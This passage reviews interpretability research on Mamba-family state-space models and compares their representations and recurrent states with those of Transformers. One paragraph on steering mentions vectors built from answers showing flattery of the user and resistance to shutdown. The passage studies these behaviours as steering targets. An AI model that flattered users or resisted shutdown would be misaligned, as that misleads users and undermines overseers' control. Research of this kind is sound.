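The token-to-token variation in the gates, which was used to choose the specialist heads, also turned out to matter little. When Jiang and Zhang changed the input to these heads' gates, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. The heads themselves are important, since suppressing their output raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. At the upper end, that reduces the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1,500.

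Removing a gate's token-dependent input leaves the gate at the value set by its learned constant, which is a milder change than closing it. The result is also compatible with the phone-book experiments, in which Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of all heads at the few tokens the answer depended on, whereas Jiang and Zhang changed about 5% of the heads and didn't measure the same predictions.

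Suppressing the specialist heads also stopped Mamba-2 2.7B from retrieving a hidden item in texts of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in all 30 trials with these heads intact and in none with them suppressed. It still succeeded in every trial when the researchers instead suppressed the same number of other heads, chosen for having the largest gate activations. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the model assigned the correct answer a high enough probability, and did not score text the model generated.

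In Mamba-1, by contrast, each channel has its own gate, and changing the gates of the specialist channels raised the loss at the start of a text by 3.02 nats in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. Jiang and Zhang suspect the results differ because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one gate. They could not isolate this cause, since the models also differ in state size and other respects.

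A successful intervention shows that a set of components matters, but not that the set is complete or that no other set would have done as well. Jiang and Zhang recommend choosing a second set by a different method and testing the components that the two sets do not share. By this standard, the case for layer 39 in the name-choice task is fairly strong, because several different methods identified it. Nobody has applied the same check to the channels within that layer.

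### A reported bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, claim to have located a weakness that limits Mamba's performance in general. They split the 130 million parameters of a 24-layer Mamba-1 model into sparsely used parts and measured how evenly each layer used them. Layer 20 stood out, and they interpreted it as a bottleneck that too much information has to pass through.

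They then looked for the activations in layer 20 that vary most with the state updates. They examined 768 components, which they call activation subspaces, and 668 qualified. They multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2, choosing the factors on general text and keeping them fixed for all later tests. They also identified a bottleneck layer for each of seven models, and report an average improvement of 8.27% across these models and six benchmarks. In the small Mamba, success at finding a hidden item rose from 84% to 92%.

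If the gains hold up, they show that rescaling one layer can improve a trained model without retraining it. They are weaker evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because the intervention changes 77% of the components in the layer. A control experiment on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also raises doubts. The unmodified model scored 72.5%, and so did the model with the chosen components of layer 20 rescaled. Rescaling other layers or randomly chosen components lowered the score. The chosen intervention therefore brought no improvement in this comparison, although Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper.

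The researchers also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on three benchmarks meant to test long inputs, although the inputs were only 1,000, 256 and 100 tokens long. Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including several timescales for the state and a form of sparse attention. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so the better scores can't confirm that layer 20 limited the original model.

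## Direct comparisons of representations in the two architectures

Researchers test whether Mamba represents text differently from a Transformer by running both on the same input and comparing their activations. They almost always compare the residual stream, because both architectures have one.

One of two opposing expectations is that the two architectures learn similar representations. According to the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues introduced in 2020, different networks that learn similar tasks converge on similar features and circuits. A model that predicts English text benefits from recognising a closing bracket or a French word, whatever its architecture. Shai and colleagues likewise expected Mamba to learn the same belief geometry as a Transformer. A broader version of the hypothesis, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, also covers models trained on different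 kinds of data, such as images and text. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that the extent of this convergence is disputed.

The recurrent state, however, is a reason to expect Mamba's representations to differ from a Transformer's. Because a Mamba model has to fit the whole text into a fixed number of values, it might lose some distinctions, merge several into one feature, or develop its own features for managing the state.

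### Steering, lenses and probes

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of three interpretability methods developed for Transformers on recurrent models. For steering, the researchers compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a Transformer of about the same size. Both models were pretrained on SlimPajama, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data.

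Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. One study computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user or resisting being shut down. Each vector was the average residual stream vector at the answer letter for answers that showed the behaviour, minus the average for answers that did not. Adding multiples of this vector changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the Transformer BTLM. In both models, steering worked best in the middle layers and had very little effect on flattery.

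One study tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on Mamba, Pythia and RWKV, another recurrent design, all trained on a public text collection, the Pile. In all three, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. Mamba's lenses were less accurate than Pythia's at the same relative depth, but recurrence may not be the reason. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores, while Pythia uses separate matrices. A lens on an early Mamba layer therefore tends to return the token the model has just read.

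The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a correct statement above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression probes scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. On two of the arithmetic tasks, they scored close to 0.5 for both models.

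These results show that simple linear methods can find directions in both residual streams. They do not show that the features are the same, because the researchers fitted each vector, lens and probe to one model at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, says that work on Transformers has still not addressed questions such as how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes across state updates.

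### Matching features one by one

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared individual features of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The two models are closely matched. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokens, both have a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and Pythia's separate output matrix accounts for the difference in parameter count. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12.

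The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. For every Pythia feature, they computed the correlation with every Mamba feature in every layer and kept the highest. A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together exactly.

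Even two training runs of the same architecture do not produce identical features, so the researchers needed a baseline for this comparison. They also matched the Pythia features with those of a Pythia model trained from a different random start, and with those of a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

| Matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
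| Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually had its match around Mamba's eighth. Correlations were slightly lower with RWKV in place of Mamba. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

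This is good evidence for universality, but it is strongest for simple features. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a bracket or a digit, and any language model has to represent the token it is reading. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The Mamba search also covered twice as many layers as the search in the second Pythia, so a close match was easier to find. Sparse autoencoders capture only some of the information in an activation, and the features they miss could differ more.

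Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared circuit. They gave Mamba random sequences in which token A is followed by B and later appears again, so B is the correct continuation. Replacing layer 17's recurrent state with one from a sequence that had a different token in place of B lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points. Replacing any other layer's state lowered it by no more than about 2 points. The short convolution in layer 17 combined A and B at the token after B, the same one-token shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in the name-choice task.

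The researchers concluded that Mamba and Transformers use the same induction algorithm. Arora and colleagues later treated the two architectures' mechanisms as different, because Mamba stores and retrieves the pair in a single layer.

### Features that might reset the state

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) looked for features that only Mamba has. They ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and examined one middle layer of each. The two models had similar training data, but the Pythia model is about half the size of the Mamba model. The autoencoder for Mamba had 12,288 features, and the one for Pythia had 32,768.

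The researchers measured the overlap between two features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. They called a Mamba feature aligned if its best overlap with any Pythia feature was above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features were aligned.

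That figure makes the match look much closer than it is. The best overlaps all fell between 0.234 and 0.411, and the researchers chose their threshold after seeing this range. Even at 0.411, if two features are equally common, only 58% of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. The researchers also did not compare these overlaps with those of random pairs. Two unrelated features would have an overlap of 0.33 by chance if each were active on half of all tokens, but only 0.005 if each were active on 1%.

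Three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that features like these reset the recurrent state at boundaries in a document.

Such a reset is possible, since a large selection gate erases most of what a layer has stored, and some Mamba heads have unusually large gates at newlines. But the only evidence for it is the passages that activate the features most. The researchers did not measure the gates or the recurrent state, and they did not switch the features off. The middle of a web address also seems an odd place to discard the preceding text. A proper test would check whether the "External links" feature raises the gates in later layers and whether older information then disappears from their states.

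The third feature responded to table timestamps, slashes and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps. The researchers suggest that Mamba merges unrelated kinds of formatting to save space in its state, but acknowledge that the smaller Mamba autoencoder could also explain the merging. The feature also comes from the residual stream, so it is at best indirect evidence of how full the state is.

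### Similar neighbours in differently shaped spaces

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared the overall arrangement of residual stream vectors. They mainly compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, which match in size and training data, but also compared Falcon-7B, a Transformer, with Falcon-Mamba-7B. Each model processed about 500,000 tokens of educational web text.

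One direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variation between token vectors in the Transformers, while the variation was spread much more evenly across directions in the Mamba models. Attention seems to cause the difference. In Jamba2, a hybrid model, the leading direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed.

The Transformer's vectors held no less usable information than Mamba's, despite their uneven spread. The researchers compressed a token's vector through a narrow autoencoder, put the reconstruction back into the model, and measured how much the predictions changed. At each level of compression, the predictions changed by a similar amount in both architectures, except that Mamba's last layer was more sensitive. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions also recovered facts such as a person's occupation about equally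 well from both.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens and found the ten nearest neighbours of each one in each model. The two lists overlapped strongly at corresponding depths. The overlap was already high after about 4% of Pythia's training, whereas the overall shape of its residual stream took about 25% to settle. Both architectures therefore seem to learn early which tokens are alike, even though they arrange the whole space differently. These correlations don't show that the models use the shared structure in the same way.

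### How token vectors change with depth

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured how similar the vectors of different tokens in a text become from layer to layer. They later added newer models, and the paper now covers six Transformers, nine recurrent models and six hybrids on seven datasets, including news, dialogue and government reports. Each input for this measurement had 2,000 tokens.

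Their main measure is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the token vectors of one text really use. The vectors form a matrix with one row per token. Its singular values σₖ measure how much the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pₖ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is 1.18, so the token vectors are nearly parallel. The researchers divided the effective rank by its largest possible value, so a score of 1 means that the vectors are as varied as they can be.

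The table gives averages over the seven datasets. For the last column, the researchers replaced most of each model's trained weights with random numbers.

| | Highest value in any layer | Share kept in the last layer | Last layer | Last layer, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.525 | 91% | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 0.606 | 30% | 0.186 | 0.679 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.488 | 36% | 0.180 | 0.732 |
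| Mamba-3 1.5B, several inputs | 0.559 | 64% | 0.363 | 0.789 |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | 0.431 | 92% | 0.407 | 0.774 |
| Average of six Transformers | 0.476 | 87% | 0.416 | 0.233 |
| Average of nine recurrent models | 0.493 | 55% | 0.274 | 0.705 |

The first three models are the fairest to compare because they are about the same size and were all trained on the Pile, while the others differ in both size and training data. In the middle of the network, the Mamba models' token vectors are about as varied as Pythia's or more varied, but they become much more alike towards the end. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the same pattern with a very similar measure, which was higher for Mamba than for Transformers in all but the final layers.

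Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent but keeps as much variety as Pythia, so recurrence alone does not force this late loss of variety. With random weights, the order of the two architectures reverses, so the loss in Mamba must come from what the model learns in training. The researchers had also randomised the table of token vectors in the recurrent models but not in the Transformers, but the order stayed reversed when they treated the table the same way in one Pythia and one Mamba model.

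Hoang and colleagues also measured how evenly the vectors change from layer to layer. They took the distance between each layer's vector and the midpoint of the vectors before and after it, then divided this by the total spread across layers. Among 24-layer models, the ratio was 0.24 to 0.26 for recurrent models and 0.29 to 0.32 for Transformers, so the vectors changed somewhat more evenly in the recurrent models.

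### What the proofs explain

Hoang and colleagues prove that softmax attention is not bound by the rank limit of a Mamba-2 head, even when its queries and keys have only two coordinates. Such an attention head can pass any number of earlier tokens to the same number of later ones with almost no mixing. The construction places the keys at different points on a circle and points each later query toward one of them. Scaling up the queries then concentrates the softmax on the chosen key. With 256 keys evenly spaced around the circle, this requires attention scores above 10,000, so two coordinates would be impractical for a real model. Heads with more coordinates can keep the keys further apart and use much smaller scores.

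Another proof shows how Mamba-2 can make tokens more alike. It starts with two token vectors that share a large component and each have a small component of their own. The researchers construct a Mamba-2 block that removes a little of these individual components and apply it repeatedly. If each pass removed 2%, for example, 27% would remain after 64 layers. The effective rank approaches 1, while the change from one layer to the next stays small and steady.

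This combination resembles what has been measured in trained Mamba models, but the proof shows only that it is possible. Reversing the sign of the block's output matrix would make the individual components grow instead. The proof also assumes that all blocks are identical, but each layer of a trained model has its own weights.

### Finding where an answer was

Hoang and colleagues tested how well a model can find information from earlier in a text, which differences in geometry don't show. They used lists of 35 random keys and values, followed by a request for one value. They trained linear probes on the last token's residual stream vector to identify which of 11 possible positions in the list held the requested pair, where guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

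At the best layer, the probe was correct 99.8% of the time for Pythia-2.8B, 70.7% for Mamba-1 2.8B and 79.8% for Mamba-2 2.7B. The gap was widest when the pair was in the middle of the list, where recurrent models averaged 40.7% and Transformers 88.2%. Gated DeltaNet's token vectors stay varied to the end, but the probe reached only 45.5% at that model's best layer, so varied vectors do not guarantee that a model can locate earlier information.

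The probe had to identify the pair's position rather than its value, and a recurrent model could return the right value without representing its position in the list. The position could also be in the recurrent state but not in the last token's vector.

### The missing comparison of recurrent states

This gap affects all the similarity measurements above, because they cover only the residual stream. Two models can have matching features at the current token while storing the preceding text very differently. Wang and Reid, for example, recovered intermediate concepts more reliably from Mamba-2's recurrent state than from its residual stream on all six types of task they tested. Paulo and colleagues also steered Mamba through its state, although steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of steering each separately.

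It is less clear which part of a Transformer to compare with a recurrent state. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the residual streams of small Transformers with the states of LSTMs and GRUs, two similar recurrent designs, trained on the same three tasks. It uses centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. Alignment between the Transformers and the recurrent networks was about 0.5 to 0.7 on two tasks and lower on the third, while the recurrent networks closely resembled one another. However, the state of an LSTM or GRU layer is a vector, so it is easier to compare with a residual stream vector than the state of a Mamba layer is, which is a much larger grid of numbers.

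## Reading concepts out of the recurrent state

The recurrent state of a Mamba layer is a grid of hundreds of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Labeling a state's numbers one at a time, for example by finding the number that rises whenever a text mentions a lamp, has no firm basis in S4, because S4's state can hold different numbers while its outputs stay the same. A short calculation shows that Mamba-2 has the same problem.

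### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

For one channel of a Mamba-2 head, the state h is a list of N numbers, which the layer updates and reads as follows:

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Take any invertible N × N matrix T. Replace h with Th, B with TB, and C with T⁻ᵀC, where T⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of T. Because α_t is a single number, multiplying the first equation by T gives an update of the same form:

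T h_t = α_t (T h_{t−1}) + Δ_t (T B_t) x_t

The output does not change either, because the two matrices cancel:

(T⁻ᵀ C_t) · (T h_t) = C_t · h_t

Suppose the state is (3, 2) and the layer reads it with C = (1, 0), which returns 3. Let T replace the two coordinates with their sum and their difference. The state becomes (5, 1) and C becomes (0.5, 0.5), which again returns 3. The two versions produce the same output for every input, although only the first keeps the 3 in its own coordinate. Mamba-2 applies a nonlinear function to each entry of B and C, which could lead training to favour some coordinates, but a researcher would have to show this for a particular model.

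In Mamba-1, each coordinate has its own decay rate, so a diagonal matrix A replaces α. Changing coordinates turns A into TAT⁻¹. If the rates all differ, this matrix is diagonal only when T only rescales and reorders the coordinates. All the channels of a Mamba-1 layer also share B and C, as *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) notes, so the rescaling and reordering must be the same in every channel. A researcher can therefore identify a coordinate by how fast it decays, but the size and sign of its value remain arbitrary.

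These changes of coordinates stay fixed for the whole text, but Rochau also considers changes that depend on the text so far. These can move the decay out of the state and into the write and read vectors, as in the attention form of the layer, so whether a number in the state fades depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

None of these changes alters the relation between a write and a later read, so a description of what the state holds has to refer to something the model writes or reads. The method that recovered key-value pairs from small recall models used the models' own token codes for this, but nobody knows what code a pretrained model uses for a lamp's location.

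### Translating the state into words

The Jacobian lens avoids the need for such codes by measuring how the state affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it for Transformers in 2026, in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the effect of a slight change in each input on each output. For the residual stream vector r_t of one layer, the lens is

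J = average of ∂Z/∂r_t over many texts and tokens

where Z is the sum of the last layer's residual stream vectors over the tokens of a text. Only the current and later tokens contribute, since a change at one token can't affect earlier ones. To read a vector, the researcher multiplies it by J, then applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get a ranking of words.

Wang and Reid replaced r_t with the recurrent state h_t, flattened into a vector. For Mamba-2 2.7B, each layer's J then has 2,560 rows and 655,360 columns, or about 1.7 billion entries. They computed J from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The lens isn't fitted to labels, so it can't memorise them as a large probe can. It also meets the requirement from the calculation above, because replacing h with Th replaces J with JT⁻¹ and leaves Jh unchanged.

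A change in the state affects the output by two routes. It alters what the layer reads at the current token, and it alters the next state, from which later tokens read. If e_t is the effect through the current read alone, the full effect g_t in a Mamba-2 head follows a recurrence that runs backwards through the text:

g_t = e_t + α_{t+1} g_{t+1}

If e is 1 at every token, a head with a constant decay of 0.9 builds up a total effect of nearly 10 over a long text, while a head with a decay of 0.5 reaches about 2. The lens therefore gives more weight to slowly fading parts of the state. Wang and Reid also built a version that leaves out the second route. For Mamba-3, whose state rotates, they measured both the state and the derivatives in coordinates that rotate with the text.

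In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out more generally that averaging makes a direction stand out in the lens if changes along it have a large effect that stays steady over later tokens and is similar in different contexts. They confirmed this in Transformers but did not test recurrent states. They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged.

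Wang and Reid computed the Jacobian of Mamba-2's residual stream at one position in each of 200 passages and compared the Jacobians in pairs. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end. A concept whose effect depends on its context can cancel out when the Jacobians are averaged, so the lens may miss it even if the state holds it.

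### Recovering concepts that the answer depends on

To test the lens, Wang and Reid used about 550 prompts from six families of tasks. Each prompt has one or more known intermediate concepts, such as Seattle in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. The score depends on the highest rank the lens gives the concept in any layer. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one whose best rank is 10 scores about one half, and one that never enters the top 100 scores 0.

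The table gives the scores for Mamba-2 2.7B. The second column shows the better of the logit lens and tuned lens scores on each task. The last column shows the scores when the researchers shuffled the coordinates of the state before reading it.

| | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, better of two older lenses | State | State and residual stream together | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
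| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Concepts across languages | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state beats the residual stream on all six tasks, and combining the two works best on five. The shuffled state scores low, so the advantage doesn't come merely from having 256 times as many numbers to read. On order of operations, however, the Jacobian lens reads the residual stream poorly, and using the tuned lens instead shrinks the state's lead from 0.335 to 0.129.

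The state's advantage is slightly less consistent in the other Mamba models. The state did better than the residual stream on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1, and on four or five in Mamba-3, depending on the version. These counts use the better of the two state lenses for each task, which slightly favours the state. Adding the state and residual stream readouts beat the residual stream alone on at least five tasks in every model. On several tasks, concepts were also most readable at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream.

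The state and residual stream lenses share many of their strongest output directions, but these directions carry little of the information about concepts. When Wang and Reid kept only the 16 most closely shared directions in each layer of Mamba-2, the combined score on multi-step questions fell from 0.679 to 0.233. Removing only those 16 lowered it to 0.643. The parts of the state with the largest average effect on the output are therefore not the best places to look for concepts.

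### Seattle, May and a list of eighty words

The scores take the best layer for each concept, so they don't show how long a concept lasts. Wang and Reid tracked one concept through a prompt about what lies across the northern border of the Space Needle's home state, which Mamba-2 correctly completes with "Canada". At the end of "Needle", both lenses recover "Seattle", which does not appear in the prompt. "Seattle" then ranks first in the recurrent state of layer 28 at every later token, but in the residual stream it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model reads "its northern border" and returns to first place at the last token.

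One would expect this pattern if the state held a concept while the residual stream dealt with the current word. But a question about the emerald, the birthstone for May, produced the opposite pattern. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100, although Mamba-2 correctly answered with the month's number, 5. The researchers chose both prompts as illustrations and did not report how often each pattern occurs. The first prompt's intermediate step is arguably Washington, so "Seattle" may persist as an association with the Space Needle rather than as a step towards the answer.

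In a broader test, the models read lists of 80 countries, names and cities. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the words so far appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The residual stream yielded about one word or fewer in these models and 2.1 in Pythia.

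Such a count could include cities that the model expects to come next, but those should also show up in the residual stream, where the counts are far lower. The counts vary with the method, so they do not measure how much the state can hold. An early version of the test that read only some of Mamba-1's layers found 0.3 words, while the full version found 7.5. Another method, which breaks the lens's output into a sum of word directions, found nearly 19 words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The models also never had to recite the list, so they may not be able to recall every word that the lens can recover.

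### Editing the state

The lens also supplies a direction in the state for each word, which researchers can use to edit it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an earlier paper by Wang and Reid, describes the method: multiply the word's row of the output matrix by the transpose of J, then scale the result to length 1. To replace one concept, with direction a, by another, with direction b, the new paper uses

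h → h + |h · a| (b − a)

If h · a is 2, the edit subtracts 2a and adds 2b. Without the absolute value, a negative h · a would push the state away from the new concept, b. Wang and Reid call this edit sign-guarded steering. They compared it with swapping the amounts of a and b in the state, which can also push the state away from b if the state already contains more of b than of a.

In the first test, the model answers a request such as "Name a country". If it would have answered "Canada", the edit replaces Canada with Brazil, and succeeds if "Brazil" enters the five most likely next words. The second test checks whether the model uses the new concept. If the question is about Sweden's capital and the edit replaces Sweden with Hungary, the target answer is "Budapest". The table shows results for sign-guarded steering applied at every prompt token in the middle half of the layers.

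| | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-3 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the new concept when asked for an example (state edited) | 290 of 446 | 258 of 335 | 662 of 728 |
| Gives the requested answer (state edited) | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Names the new concept instead of the answer (state edited) | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Gives the requested answer (state and residual stream edited) | 4 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
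| Names the new concept instead of the answer (both edited) | 55 of 90 | 37 of 90 | 74 of 90 |

The naming results depend on the direction of the edit. Random edits of the same size never succeeded in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and succeeded at most ten times in Mamba-3. Exchanging the two concepts in the state also had little effect, succeeding 31 times in Mamba-1, once in Mamba-2 and 7 times in Mamba-3.

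The second test gives much weaker results. Each model gave the requested answer once in 90 trials without any edit, so the state edits achieved almost nothing in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. This is partly because the models are small and answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. If a model hasn't stored the capital of Hungary, no edit can make it give that answer. The Mamba-1 edits also covered only 12 layers of the state in this test, compared with 33 in the naming test. An older form of the edit, applied to all 33 layers with the lens that ignores later states, produced 7 requested answers in Mamba-1. The same form produced 19 in Mamba-3.

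When an edit fails, the model often names the new concept instead of giving the requested answer. In the Sweden example, Mamba-2 originally answered "Stockholm". Editing the state alone changed this to "Budapest", but editing the residual stream as well changed it to "Hungary". In Mamba-3, adding the residual stream edit eliminated all 16 successes. The same behaviour occurs in Pythia, which has no recurrent state. It named the new concept in 72 of 90 trials and gave the requested answer in 2. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including competition between the concept and the answer as outputs, but could not distinguish between these causes.

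Adding a lens direction to the state may also be a problem, because the direction describes how the model reads the state, not what it writes there. The change of coordinates from h to Th multiplies the state's contents by T but lens directions by T⁻ᵀ, before scaling. The same method would therefore make a different edit in a model with identical outputs, even though the lens would return the same words for both models.

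Wang and Reid also tried removing concepts from Mamba-2's state. At every token in each of the 33 middle layers, they deleted up to ten of the lens directions that best accounted for the lens's readout there. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The same information could easily have survived in other directions, as it did when single probe directions were deleted from small models. The result is therefore compatible with the model using its state, but it doesn't support the idea that these particular directions are necessary.

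Whether a concept can be read from the state, whether it can change the output and whether the model uses it in reasoning are thus separate questions. In Mamba-2, the lens can read concepts from the state, and edits based on it can make the model say a chosen word, but there is almost no evidence that the model uses the lens's directions to work out answers. The evidence is stronger for Mamba-3, where edits to the state alone changed 15 answers to the one that follows from the new concept, while random edits changed none.

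### Features with the shape of one write

The Jacobian lens can only find concepts that correspond to a word in the vocabulary, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limit. WriteSAE, which Young introduced, adapts sparse autoencoders to what a layer writes to its state. Young worked mainly with Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose Gated DeltaNet heads each keep a state of 128 × 128 numbers. An ordinary autoencoder would treat this state as a list of 16,384 numbers, and each of its features could blend the writes of many tokens. WriteSAE restricts every feature to the outer product of one address and one value, which together take only 256 numbers. This restriction is not arbitrary, because an outer product remains an outer product in any coordinates.

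Young trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on a head's states from 5,000 web passages, with 32 features active at a time. In the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of these features were ever active on new text. One responded to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another to fragments of proper nouns that the text had just introduced.

A feature has the same shape as a write, so it can replace one. At a given token, Young subtracted the model's own write from the state, added the most active feature at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and let the model continue. Young measured the damage as the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero when they are identical. The table compares the median damage from this replacement with that from deleting the write and from inserting a random feature. The last column gives the share of positions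 at which the most active feature did less damage than deletion.

| | Chosen feature | Write deleted | Random feature | Better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Replacing a write with a feature did less damage than deleting it at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions in Qwen. The features therefore capture something about individual writes, and the result also holds in Mamba-2. But doing less damage than deletion is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median damage from replacement was still about 70% of the damage from deletion. In layer 9, a typical feature changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of the positions where it replaced a write.

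WriteSAE's special shape made almost no difference on the layer 9 head. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the same head and reduced its output to the single best-fitting outer product. This did less damage than deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. In a separate test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, at 82.9% against 76.3%.

### Predicting the effect on the next word

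Suppose a researcher adds a small amount ε of a feature with address p and value v to the state of a Gated DeltaNet head. Later writes hardly affect this addition if their keys are nearly at right angles to p, so it mostly just fades. Young estimates the resulting change in a word's score at a later token t as

change in score ≈ ε × G × (p · q_t) × (v · u)

Here q_t is the vector the head uses to read its state, and u is the word's row in the output matrix. G is mainly the product of the decay factors applied since the addition. If ε = 1, G = 0.8, p · q_t = 0.5 and v · u = 3, the word's score rises by 1.2, which makes the word about 3.3 times as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same.

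The formula omits all the layers between the head and the output, so G has to account for their effect too. Young reports that the formula explains a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects and describes it as having no fitted parameters. According to an appendix, however, Young fitted a separate G for each combination of prompt, feature and word, which makes the close match much less surprising.

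Using the formula to edit the state is a stricter test. Young used it to choose a value that should make a given word more likely, then wrote that value into the state at one position. The word's score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured size of the change was only 0.16. Young got a stronger effect by writing the value at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal write strength. Words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, compared with a third of trials without the edit. Words initially ranked below about 10,000th never appeared.

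### Where WriteSAE fails

The formula does not work for Mamba-2. In the head where the replacement test succeeded, the formula predicted effects slightly worse than guessing the average, and in 3,600 trials, edits based on it did not make the chosen words appear more often. Young attributes this to differences in how the two architectures fade and write their states, and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. But a Mamba-2 head also adds an outer product for each token, so the shape of the write cannot explain why the formula fails.

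In a head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, replacing a write with the chosen feature worked better than deleting the write at only 48% of positions, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder had reconstructed that head's states more accurately than those of the smaller model. Accurate reconstruction of a whole state evidently doesn't guarantee features that can replace individual writes.

The contrast was even sharper in a DeltaNet head. Its few write-like features pointed in almost the same direction as the model's own writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, yet replacement again did no better than chance. Young attributes this to DeltaNet not fading its state, so that the state reflects the accumulated history more than the latest write, and the features match the average direction of many writes.

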